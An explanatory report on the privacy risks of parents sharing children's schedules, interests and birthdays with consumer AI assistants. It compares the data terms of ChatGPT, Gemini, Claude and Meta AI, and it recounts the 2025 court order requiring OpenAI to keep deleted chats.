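# Children's schedules, interests and birthdays in consumer AI assistants: privacy risks and the data rules that apply

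## What families tell AI assistants, and how the assistants store it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI or Alexa+, is a consumer product built on a language model that answers questions, makes plans and carries out tasks for a user. Many parents now use one for family admin. They ask for a week of dinners, paste in a letter from school, or connect the family calendar and ask what they are about to forget. In doing so, they share a lot about their children, most of whom have never used the product. The legal term for the person a piece of information is about is the "data subject". Here the data subject is usually a child while the user is an adult, and this difference causes most of the legal and practical problems.

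### How common this is

In *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, the sociologist Marianne Cooper (2026) writes that enthusiasts of "Care AI" promise an assistant that summarises the school's messages, picks out what needs doing and sends a reminder about back-to-school night. Start-ups sell products for this. Partnership on AI's *Can AI Apps Help Carry the Mental Load for Moms?* mentions one, Ohai, and lists what such "family assistants" track, including sports practices, birthday parties and play dates.

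It is harder to tell how many parents share such details with AI assistants. The most useful figures are in *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents, 65% of them women, by the children's hospital Lurie Children's. It found that 81% had used AI for some parenting task, and 43% of that group did so weekly, or about a third of the whole sample. Two in three said AI had reduced their mental load, meaning the constant anticipating and remembering that a household takes.

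Lurie Children's did not publish how it found respondents or worded its questions, so "used AI for parenting" could mean anything from asking one question about a fever to sharing calendars for a year. The five most common uses were health information (53%), meal planning (49%), behaviour advice (43%), homework help (42%) and ideas for activities (37%). Scheduling was not among them. The survey is decent evidence that parents tell assistants about their children, especially their children's health, but it doesn't show how many have connected a calendar or a mailbox.

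Some evidence suggests that women may be the ones telling assistants about their families. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) reports that people with typically feminine first names made up 17.6% of active ChatGPT users just after its release and 52.4% by June 2025. These figures don't show how many users were mothers, but Axios also interviewed mothers about ChatGPT. One, with two young children, said it had become "like an extended village of my parenting", while others were wary of letting it into their lives.

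### Given, incidental and inferred data

In an invented example, a mother connects her Google Calendar to an assistant and types a few lines about her daughter, Maya. Maya turns nine on 14 March, trains with a football club on Tuesdays at 4 pm, sees a speech therapist and loves dinosaurs. The mother wants help planning a birthday party and remembering the shin pads.

Those facts are the data she gives on purpose. She chose them, she could list them if someone asked, and she has a reason for each. (Even here there is slightly more than she may have noticed: an age and a birthday together make a full date of birth.)

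Google stores a calendar entry as a record with many fields, though it looks like a line of text on a phone. Google's *Events*, a reference page for programmers, lists a title, a free-text description, a location, start and end times, the dates when someone created and last changed the entry, and the names and email addresses of its creator and organiser. The companion page, Google's *Calendar API . events*, adds attachments and attendees. So the Tuesday entry may include the club's street address and the coach's email, and a party invitation may include the names of a dozen other children, or their parents' addresses. If the mother connects her mailbox as well, the first newsletter gives the assistant the name of Maya's school. The mother never decided to tell the assistant any of this, and the parents of the children on the guest list may not use an assistant.

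Families don't enter the last kind of data directly, but an assistant could infer it from their calendar. A few weeks of entries could show that the house is empty on Tuesday afternoons. A therapist's name that recurs every week suggests a health or developmental condition. If every other weekend is labeled "Dad's", the calendar also shows a custody arrangement.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models reveal this kind of combined information in ordinary answers. They wrote 288 synthetic cases in which several past chats together reveal something sensitive that no single chat does. In one example, the user notes an appointment date in one chat and mentions a booking code in another, and a public directory later shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these details reveal who is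 going to counselling, where and when. The researchers then gave the model an everyday task that did not need the sensitive fact, such as writing a packing list, and told it not to volunteer private details.

Across six systems for storing memories, the answers revealed the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When the model received the full chat history instead of selected memories, its answers did so in 22.9% of cases. The main tests used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the rates for the large commercial assistants could well differ. The test was strict, since an answer counted only if it linked the right person to the service, the place and the date, and a case counted only if this happened in at least two of three tries. Maya's mother can read every line before she sends it and still miss the problem, because no single line contains the sensitive fact.

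### The path of one calendar entry

Suppose she asks ChatGPT on a Monday evening what Maya needs for the next day. The Tuesday football entry goes through much the same stages in every assistant, though the details differ. The settings below are OpenAI's as of August 2026.

She had earlier authorised a connector, which is a permission that lets an assistant access another account. ChatGPT could then reach the same content as her Google account. OpenAI says ChatGPT may ask for approval again before it reads something, and that some connected apps also let it create or update information.

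When she asks her question, the assistant requests Tuesday's events from Google, which returns the matching records. OpenAI says an ordinary connection of this kind fetches the data needed for each request and does not automatically build a synced index of her data in advance.

Next, the software inserts the returned text into the model's prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives when it writes an answer: her question, the earlier conversation, any stored facts that seem relevant, and now the football session with any attached details. The model has no other way to use a calendar. Some of this text can also be sent to other services. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may share relevant parts of the conversation with an app it uses, along with stored memories if the settings allow it. The conversation may also affect the wording of a web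 search.

The assistant answers that football is at four and lists shin pads and a water bottle. It keeps that answer in a chat log with the rest of the conversation, so OpenAI now holds a paraphrase of the original entry, which Google still holds.

The assistant may also keep another copy in Memory, which stores facts about a user and their family for reuse in later conversations. If the mother has Memory switched on, "Maya trains on Tuesdays" may come up months later in a chat about something else. OpenAI allows new memories from some connected sources but not others, so she can't know whether the detail was saved without checking.

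OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, with exceptions for text the user pastes in, conversations the user submits as feedback, and anything that appears in ChatGPT's responses. Unless the user has turned off the setting that allows their chats to improve the model, a response such as "Maya has football at four" may therefore be used for training, even though the calendar record it came from is not. OpenAI's page on Google data does not cover whether staff might read the conversation.

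A mother who wants to delete this information must take several steps. If she deletes the chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already removed her identity from it or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Disconnecting the calendar stops the assistant from reading it again but leaves old chats and saved memories in place. Deleting a memory does not disconnect the calendar.

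### Contextual integrity

Very little of this information is secret in the usual sense, since the coach already knows about football and the therapist about therapy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity describes the problem better than secrecy does. In her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", she argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes privacy in this sense as a flow that "conforms to the governing norms of a specific social context". *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts this with sorting facts into public and private. On Nissenbaum's account, sharing the same fact can be fine in one setting and a violation in another, depending on people's roles and purposes.

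At Maya's therapy appointment, her mother tells the therapist which sounds Maya struggles with so that the therapist can help. The therapist might pass this on to Maya's doctor, or to a teacher who supports her in class, and few parents would object if they had agreed to it. Maya's football coach might take the news well, but he has no role in her treatment, and it is for the family to decide whether he hears about it. The appointment is in the calendar only because her mother has to drive her there.

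An assistant keeps all of this together. The therapy appointment and the football session are both plain text in the prompt, with no label for who may hear about them. If the mother asks for a short message telling the coach that Maya will miss training, a reply that mentions only "an appointment" respects the setting the information came from. Mentioning speech therapy would not, even though it is true and the mother supplied it.

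Slips of this type were common in *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory. It includes 729 tasks in which some stored details belong in the answer and others do not. Without memory, about 3% of tasks leaked a detail that should have been left out, compared with between 58% and 72% with four ordinary memory systems. Limiting recall to what the task required reduced the share for one of these systems from 58% to 32%. With memory off, only 34% of answers were helpful, compared with 75% or more with the ordinary systems, so a parent who wants the assistant to remember the shin pads also has to accept some leakage.

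An assistant's reply can reveal a sensitive fact without naming it. Huang and colleagues had five recent models reply to routine messages on behalf of invented adults, then had another model guess each sender's health, religion or finances from the reply. In their example, a hotel booking for a traveller with diabetes includes requests for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the travel coordinator can work out the condition. Under instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but the fact was still among the guessing model's top three guesses in 25.2% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses. The figures for Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash were about 16%. These rates count a case if any one of five replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single message is lower. A similar message about Maya might be a note asking holiday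 camp staff to let her finish her sentences. Her mother may want the camp to know that, or she may have asked only for a note about pick-up times.

Some families have asked for information to be kept separate between these settings. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) describes a household with separate AI agents acting as therapist, household manager and tutor. Each agent has its own privacy boundary and asks for consent before sharing anything with another, and the system gradually deletes what it no longer needs for safety. The connected assistant in Maya's house does nearly the opposite, using one memory for every role.

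### What parents think about privacy

Some parents already reason as Nissenbaum does, without using her terms. For *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps*, Chen, Gumusel and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine parents in the US Midwest between February and June 2026, each with a child aged 8 to 12. One father described filling in forms with his children and explaining "why it's reasonable to give this information in this context". He would then point out that a gaming site didn't need the same details.

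The interviews were about mobile apps, not AI assistants, so they are only indirect evidence here. Parents mostly described privacy as control over what they disclosed, and several extended that to their children. One mother wanted to choose deliberately for her daughter, who could not yet choose for herself. Another parent posted little online so that the children would have less to worry about later. Most of the parents' fears involved crimes such as identity theft, fraudulent claims and scam calls. Fewer saw the design of everyday apps as a risk in itself, and one admitted to trading personal information for free services "without any careful thinking".

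Nine parents are too few to represent parents in general, and this group skewed heavily towards people at universities (three were professors). Chen and colleagues suspect that they were more alert to privacy than most. If so, the gap they found is probably wider among other parents. Connecting a calendar falls within that gap because it involves no thief or suspicious link, the service is useful, and parents share the information themselves.

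National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) reports a much larger poll, conducted in September 2026, in which 86% of 1,528 US parents supported banning technology companies from harvesting children's data and 10% were opposed. Republican and Democratic parents were only four points apart. However, the National Parents Union is an advocacy group, and "harvesting" is a loaded word that suggests a company taking something. A parent could support that ban and see no contradiction in connecting the family calendar to an assistant.

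### Three questions for every case

Partnership on AI advises parents to ask, before they share anything, how a company stores the data, whether it passes the data on and whether it trains models with it. These are good questions, but they cover what happens after the company has the data. For children, it helps to consider first what the family tells the assistant.

Which law applies can depend on who supplied the data. COPPA, the US children's privacy law, covers what online services collect from a child under 13, so it generally does not cover information that a parent types in or shares by connecting an account. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, protects children's data regardless of who entered it.

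Who keeps a child's information, and for how long, can vary even for a single football session, because the calendar, the chat log and the assistant's memory each follow their own rules. A copy may also have gone to another app.

Maya's mother gave the information to get a child to training on time. Using it to train a model or choose advertisements would be a different purpose, and she may never have agreed to it.

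## A family calendar connected to a general chatbot

Maya's mother could connect her calendar to any of four widely used assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI. All four answer the question about shin pads in much the same way, but the companies differ in what data they keep afterwards and how else they may use it. A parent has to piece together those differences from several help pages for each product.

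### Terms in late 2026

The comparison below draws mainly on OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* and Meta's instructions for connecting a calendar for use with its AI glasses. Information about some default settings comes from other sources. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory is on by default except in the EU and some other European countries. Gadget Hacks reported the same year that Gemini saves adults' activity by default. Klaviyo, a marketing software company with its own ChatGPT connector, tells customers that OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless users opt out.

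"Not on the calendar page" means only that the company doesn't mention the point on its help page for the calendar connection. Its general privacy policy may cover it.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the connector reads | Whatever the connected Google account can open | Events, emails and files in Google Workspace | Events and calendars, including calendars other people share with the user | Events in the Google or Outlook calendars the user has selected |
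| What the company copies and stores | Details that end up in the chat and, where allowed, in memory | Connected-app data, with the saved chat | Retrieved data, with the chat | Events from the past few months and the next few |
| Memory on by default? | Yes, outside Europe (2025 report) | Depends on account and region; personalisation from connected apps is opt-in | Not on the calendar page | Not on the calendar page |
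| Chats train models by default? | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes for adults, while "Keep activity" is on | Yes, unless the user opts out; new users choose at sign-up | Calendar data never; chats not on the calendar page |
| Human review | Not on the calendar page | Yes, for a subset of chats | Not on the calendar page | Not on the calendar page |
| Time to deletion | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat, with exceptions | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat; up to five years, de-identified, if training is on | No date on the calendar page |
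| Advertising | Ads on the Free and Go plans, matched to the conversation | Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads | No ads | Meta announced in 2025 that chats would inform ads |

Claude can open calendars that other people have shared with the user. If Maya's father shares his, Claude can read his entries too, although he may never have used it. The connector can also create, change and delete events and answer invitations. By default Claude asks before it acts, but in a setting called Auto mode it can go ahead unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some. (Permissions like these are also what a hostile calendar invitation tries to exploit.)

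Anthropic writes that Claude retrieves the minimum it needs, and only when the user asks for something that requires it. Meta, by contrast, keeps a rolling window of several months of events, so it apparently has a copy of Maya's Tuesday schedule before anyone asks about it. Disconnecting the calendar ends Meta AI's access, but Meta does not say on that page when it deletes the events it has stored.

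Engadget's article *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* also described a memory system that OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026. The system records memories through a process called "dreaming", which OpenAI was also extending to free accounts, and revises them over time. A note that Maya is about to turn nine could become a note that she is nine. This is handy for a parent, but it also means a detail supplied for one party can stay current for years.

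### Maya's week in Claude and in Gemini

Suppose the mother connects her calendar to Claude, leaves model training on and asks what Maya has this week. Claude lists football on Tuesday and speech therapy on Thursday, and cites the entries it used. Anthropic stores the retrieved calendar data with the chat. It does not train on the calendar records, but it may train on Claude's reply, which contains details from them.

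If the mother has training turned on, Anthropic may keep the chat in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. The page does not explain whether de-identifying a chat removes the name of a child mentioned in it or only the account holder's. If she deletes the chat, it leaves her history at once and Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. A family timetable is unlikely to be flagged by the automated system that detects violations of Anthropic's usage policy, but flagged chats can be kept for two years and their safety scores for seven.

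She is more likely to extend the retention period by giving the reply a thumbs-up out of politeness. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company then keeps the whole conversation for up to five years. That includes the reply about speech therapy but not the raw calendar records.

If she would rather keep Maya's information out of training altogether, she can turn off training in Claude and still use the calendar. She can't do both in Gemini. Gemini can use Workspace, which includes Calendar, only while a setting called Keep activity is on, and that setting also lets Google train models on her saved chats and have people review some of them. Turning it off keeps her future chats out of training, but Gemini then loses access to her calendar.

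Suppose she accepts this and asks Gemini in February to help plan the party for 14 March. Under the default setting, Google deletes the chat after 18 months, in August of the following year, when Maya is ten. If a reviewer has read it, Google may keep a copy for up to three years, until a few weeks before Maya's twelfth birthday, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

Reviewers judge whether replies were inaccurate, poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a message such as "My daughter Maya has speech therapy" still includes the child's name and her therapy. Google advises users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A parent who connects a calendar can't really follow that advice, because she doesn't choose which entries the assistant brings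 into the chat.

### When the assistant repeats the calendar

All four companies make some promise not to train on calendar data. Tracing one entry, "Maya, football, Tuesday, 4 pm", after it leaves the calendar shows how much each promise covers.

The promise not to train on connected data covers the calendar record itself, but it mostly stops applying once the assistant repeats the information in a reply, such as "Maya has football at four". OpenAI makes an exception for anything in ChatGPT's responses. Anthropic similarly states that it may train its models on replies from Claude that include specific information from a connector, if the user allows training.

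Google's policy is similar in effect. Google says in *About personalization with Connected Apps* that it does not train models directly on Calendar, but that it does train them on Gemini activity, which includes data from connected apps, when Keep activity is on. It explains its reasoning in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* with the example of a driver who asks for a licence plate number. The photo of the plate is only "referenced" to produce the reply, while Google trains on prompts and responses after taking steps to filter or obscure the personal data in them. Maya's protection therefore depends on how well that filtering works.

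Meta's promise has the broadest wording. It says calendar data is "never used to train" its models. But Meta does not mention the chatbot's replies on that page, so it is unclear whether a reply that repeats a calendar entry still counts as calendar data.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat text that a user copies out of a calendar as ordinary chat, and text typed by hand never goes through the connector. A parent who types out the week instead of connecting the calendar therefore gets less protection for those facts than one who connects it, although she decides what goes in.

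So the promise mainly protects what the assistant reads but does not repeat, such as the coach's email address or the names on the party invitation. This is useful because the mother never decided to share those details. The promise gives the least protection to the facts she asks about, because the assistant repeats them in its answers. In ChatGPT, she can protect those facts too by turning off the training setting, "Improve the model for everyone". Turning off Claude's training setting does nearly the same.

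ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company terms, shows that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 has new wording saying that data Claude retrieves from connected services "becomes part of your Inputs". The policy allows training on inputs unless the user opts out, so, read alone, it permits the training that the help page rules out. The help page is more specific, and nothing here suggests that Anthropic trains on raw calendars. Still, the promise a parent would want to rely on is in the less formal document, and such documents change quickly. OpenAI's page on Google data, for example, now includes a promise about advertising that an earlier version lacked.

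### Model training

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it gets better at predicting text. It would not store Maya's football session as a file that someone could later find and delete, so opting out affects only future training. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats in new training runs, but it does not remove them from runs already under way or from finished models. Deleting a chat does not remove it from those runs or models either.

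Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still use a conversation to improve its models if its systems flag it for safety review or the user submits it as feedback. OpenAI's training setting covers saved memories as well as chats, according to the company's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Parents who think of saved memories as private may not expect this.

Anthropic's current terms stem from a change it announced in August 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep chats for five years instead of 30 days, but only new and resumed ones. Anthropic said the data would help it detect scams and abuse and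 make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes to terms of service, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic described it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions have some merit. Anthropic asked every user to choose, rather than just adding a setting to a menu. But its policy since July 2026 still permits training "unless you opt out", so permission is the default under the written terms.

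The risk of a stranger reading about Maya depends on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data word for word. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models "do not store text like a database" and instead pick up general patterns. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries, including requests to repeat a single word forever, and extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text.

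Those models are old now, and a model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training data. One girl's football practice would appear in a handful of chats, probably after some filtering. I would guess that a stranger extracting it is not the risk that matters most to a parent.

Someone outside the family is more likely to see a child's calendar details through human review or long retention than through a model trained on them. But a parent can't check whether a model was trained on those details, and a company can't easily remove one fact from a finished model.

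### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI shows ads below ChatGPT's replies to people on the Free and low-cost Go plans. Suppose Maya's mother is on the Free plan and asks for dinosaur party ideas. She might well see an ad for dinosaur balloons. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, lists the factors that determine which ad she sees, including the context and intent of the conversation, the ad's wording, the page it links to and "context hints" from the advertiser.

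If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI may also draw on her past chats and memories, so Maya's love of dinosaurs could influence an ad shown weeks later in a chat about something else. If it is off, OpenAI still matches ads to the current chat. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but have no access to chats, memories or personal details, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI also says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

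OpenAI now promises not to use data from connected Google apps, including Calendar, to target or serve ads, but it makes the same exceptions as for training, including one for data that appears in ChatGPT's response. Read literally, this lets OpenAI use a child's calendar details for ads once ChatGPT repeats them in a response, such as "Maya has football at four". Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" may not prevent this, because OpenAI describes that setting as a control on training.

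Meta, which sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its apps in most regions. It said it would not show ads based on conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health and religion. Under that policy, a chat about football boots for a nine-year-old could lead to boot ads on Instagram. A chat about speech therapy should be excluded as a health subject, if Meta's systems recognise it as one. On its calendar page, Meta rules out training but makes no promise about advertising.

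Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* stated in July 2026 that "Claude remains ad-free". Both statements describe current practice, and Google's explicitly allows for change.

### Product improvement

"Improving our services" is a wider purpose than training, and users have less control over it. Google uses the phrase to cover measuring how people use Gemini, developing new products and working out which model should handle which question. No Gemini setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons when Keep activity is off.

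Most of this is probably harmless to Maya, because a statistic showing that many people ask about children's parties in spring reveals nothing about her. But feedback includes the actual text of chats. When a user with Keep activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. If Google's teams review this data, Google keeps it for up to three years. A mother who reports that Gemini got the kick-off time wrong may also send Google the therapy appointment.

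ConductAtlas' comparison shows that Anthropic's July 2026 policy also widened its research purposes to include subjects such as AI's effects on society, and that Anthropic may publish findings in aggregated or de-identified form.

### Who gets to choose

The companies' best argument is that the product works. In October 2026, Amanda Caswell, who has three children with soccer games, therapy and dentist appointments, handed the family's admin to Meta's assistant for the Tom's Guide article *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager*. The article reports that her household was more organised than ever. That is one technology writer's experience, but Maya's mother has the same jobs to do. OpenAI also says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertising pays for free and low-cost access, which matters to families who can't afford a subscription.

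Users can delete chats, disconnect accounts and, in ChatGPT and Claude, opt out of having their data used for training without losing the calendar connection. Excluding raw calendar records from training also limits how the companies use them.

Critics object first to the defaults. In *Anthropic's privacy pivot*, Palmer argued in August 2025 that the industry was converging on collecting data unless users opt out. He dismissed Anthropic's stated reasons and thought the company wanted conversations so it could compete with OpenAI and Google. His guess about motive is hard to test, and both it and the stated reasons could be true. His point about defaults is stronger, since a default applies to everyone who never opens the settings.

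The other objection is that none of these controls belongs to the child. Google offers a good example in Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini combine what it finds in a user's calendar, email, photos and searches. Google restricts it to adults and excludes supervised accounts, the kind parents set up for children. Yet it promises insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world". The age limit stops Maya from turning the feature on. It does nothing to keep her out of the data. (As of its beta release, Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.)

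Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for having the necessary rights and permissions for other people's information before they connect a service. To follow this, Maya's mother would need to think about the coach, the therapist and a dozen party guests before connecting her calendar. Hardly anyone will do that. The critics are right about this, although a better settings menu wouldn't solve the problem. A nine-year-old can't judge whether to let her data be used for training, so an adult has to decide for her, and at present that is whichever adult owns the account.

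### What a parent can change

Turning off model training is the least disruptive step in ChatGPT and Claude because the calendar keeps working, but in Gemini it means losing the whole connection. The closest alternative in Gemini is to have chats deleted automatically after three months instead of 18. This removes older chats but not copies that reviewers have already seen. Users of all three assistants can also avoid rating replies without losing any features.

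ChatGPT users who turn off ad personalisation still see ads based on the current chat. To avoid ads, they can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan with fewer messages a day.

Turning off memory is more inconvenient, since she will have to explain again who Maya is and when Maya trains. She could instead leave it on and remove individual details. ChatGPT can list the chats, memories or connected emails that shaped a reply, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original. In Gemini, she has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions the fact, because Gemini can retrieve it from either. Courts can also require companies to keep deleted chats, as a US court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

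Temporary chats suit one-off questions about sensitive things. ChatGPT's version neither uses nor updates memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, and Anthropic does not train on Claude's "incognito" chats. If the mother wants advice on practising speech sounds at home, she could ask in a temporary chat. But the assistant won't remember the answer next week, and she has to supply the background each time.

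A separate calendar for the assistant takes more work. With Meta AI, a parent can put football and school events in one calendar and therapy in another, then select only the first. With Claude, a second calendar in the same Google account does little to limit access, because Claude can view every calendar that account can open. She would need to connect a second Google account that holds only the entries she is happy to share. She would then have to keep two calendars up to date, and the assistant might schedule a play date during speech therapy. To avoid most clashes, she could use Google Calendar's option to share the full calendar with the second account as free or busy times without titles.

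The last option is to rewrite the entries. "Maya speech therapy", with the therapist's name, the clinic's address and a note about which sounds to practise, could become "M appointment, leave 3:05". The assistant can still remind the parent when to leave and warn her about a clash, but it can't give directions to the clinic, remind her to bring the practice sheet or answer "when did we last see the therapist?" The parent also has to clear the location, description and guest list, because the connector can read those fields too. Even then, an appointment at the same time every week may hint at its purpose.

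A child's birthday party is easier to plan without sharing personal details. The calendar entry can be "party, 14 March", with no name or age, and a parent can ask the assistant for games that suit a group of nine-year-olds who like dinosaurs. The suggestions will be almost as useful, because they don't depend on which child the party is for.

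## The 2025 court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period doesn't apply to chats that the law requires it to keep. For more than four months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case about newspaper articles required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats of ChatGPT's consumer users around the world.

### How a copyright case reached deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models without permission. Other publishers and many authors sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles 16 such suits together, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The news organisations say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles in its answers. The record of users' questions and ChatGPT's replies, which the lawyers call "output log data",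 is the obvious evidence for that claim.

In January 2025 the news organisations complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs and asked the court to make it keep everything. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused at first. She asked OpenAI whether it could set apart the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them, and by May she still had no clear answer. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from that day until she said otherwise. The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

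A preservation order like this one requires a party to keep possible evidence while the court decides what the other side may see. It doesn't give anyone the right to read the material. Even without an order, US companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Their lawyers usually issue a "legal hold", an internal instruction to suspend routine deletion. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept.

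A company must obey a court order to keep data even if it has its own deletion schedule or has promised customers it will delete the data. Privacy laws are a harder case because they also bind the company. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) concludes that US courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law alone as a reason to destroy potential evidence, and will expect the company to separate the data and restrict access to it instead.

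OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the products affected: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores, were exempt. The order therefore applied to families but mostly not to big companies and universities. It also applied to any family-organiser app that sent parents' messages through the API without a zero-retention agreement. The wording seems to cover temporary chats too, because OpenAI would otherwise have deleted them.

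OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides agreed to and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved. OpenAI still had to store the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to several dozen web domains, mostly news sites, that the news organisations had named.

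### Why the judges wanted deleted chats

OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of saved conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. It also cited the engineering work involved and its users' privacy. Its lawyers wrote in a June 2025 objection that the order forced the company to "jettison its commitment" to let users decide whether it kept their chats.

Wang worried that the surviving logs, even billions of them, would be a biased sample if people who delete their chats use ChatGPT differently from people who don't. Her *Order* of 16 May 2025, which refused to reconsider the first order, repeats an example she had given the lawyers in January, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the whole case, upheld her order on 26 June.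 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

This was a guess about users, and neither judge had figures to support it. Many people presumably delete chats because they are about their family, as Maya's mother would. Wang accepted in her May orders that she had not yet decided whether the deleted chats were relevant enough to justify the burden. But it made some sense to preserve the data first, because a court can later let a company delete data but can't bring back what the company has destroyed. At a hearing on 27 May, she told the lawyers that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

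### Maya's birthday chat

Suppose Maya's mother lived in the US and used the free version of ChatGPT. She planned Maya's eighth birthday in a chat that also contained the weekly timetable. When she deleted the chat on 10 June 2025, it disappeared from her history at once. OpenAI would ordinarily have removed it from its systems by 10 July, but under the order it kept her messages and ChatGPT's replies in a separate store.

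OpenAI says that only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could open that store, and only to meet legal obligations. The hold therefore didn't allow OpenAI to train models on the chat or use it for advertising. In October 2025 the company said it was still storing data from April to September of that year and would not hand it to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". Most likely, nobody ever read the chat. Maya's mother would still have been wrong to think it was gone, and as long as a copy exists, someone could steal it or demand it in another case.

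The outcome depended heavily on dates and places that she had no reason to think about:

| If she deleted the chat | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|
| In February 2025 | Removed it on the usual schedule, before the order |
| In June 2025, in the US | Kept it, and still had it in October 2025 |
| In June 2025, in the UK | Kept it at first; the duty to do so ended with the October agreement |
| In November 2025 | Returned to the usual schedule |

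(The store starts in April, before the order, probably because chats deleted in mid-April were still waiting out their 30 days on 13 May.)

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The news organisations also wanted to read chats that users had never deleted. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample was drawn at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. It could therefore include a chat about Maya's seventh birthday in March 2024 that is still in her mother's history, but not the birthday chat from 2025.

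According to a brief that OpenAI filed in December 2025, the news organisations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They needed a sample because OpenAI compresses old chats, and OpenAI said it could not search for every chat that mentioned the Times without decompressing billions of them.

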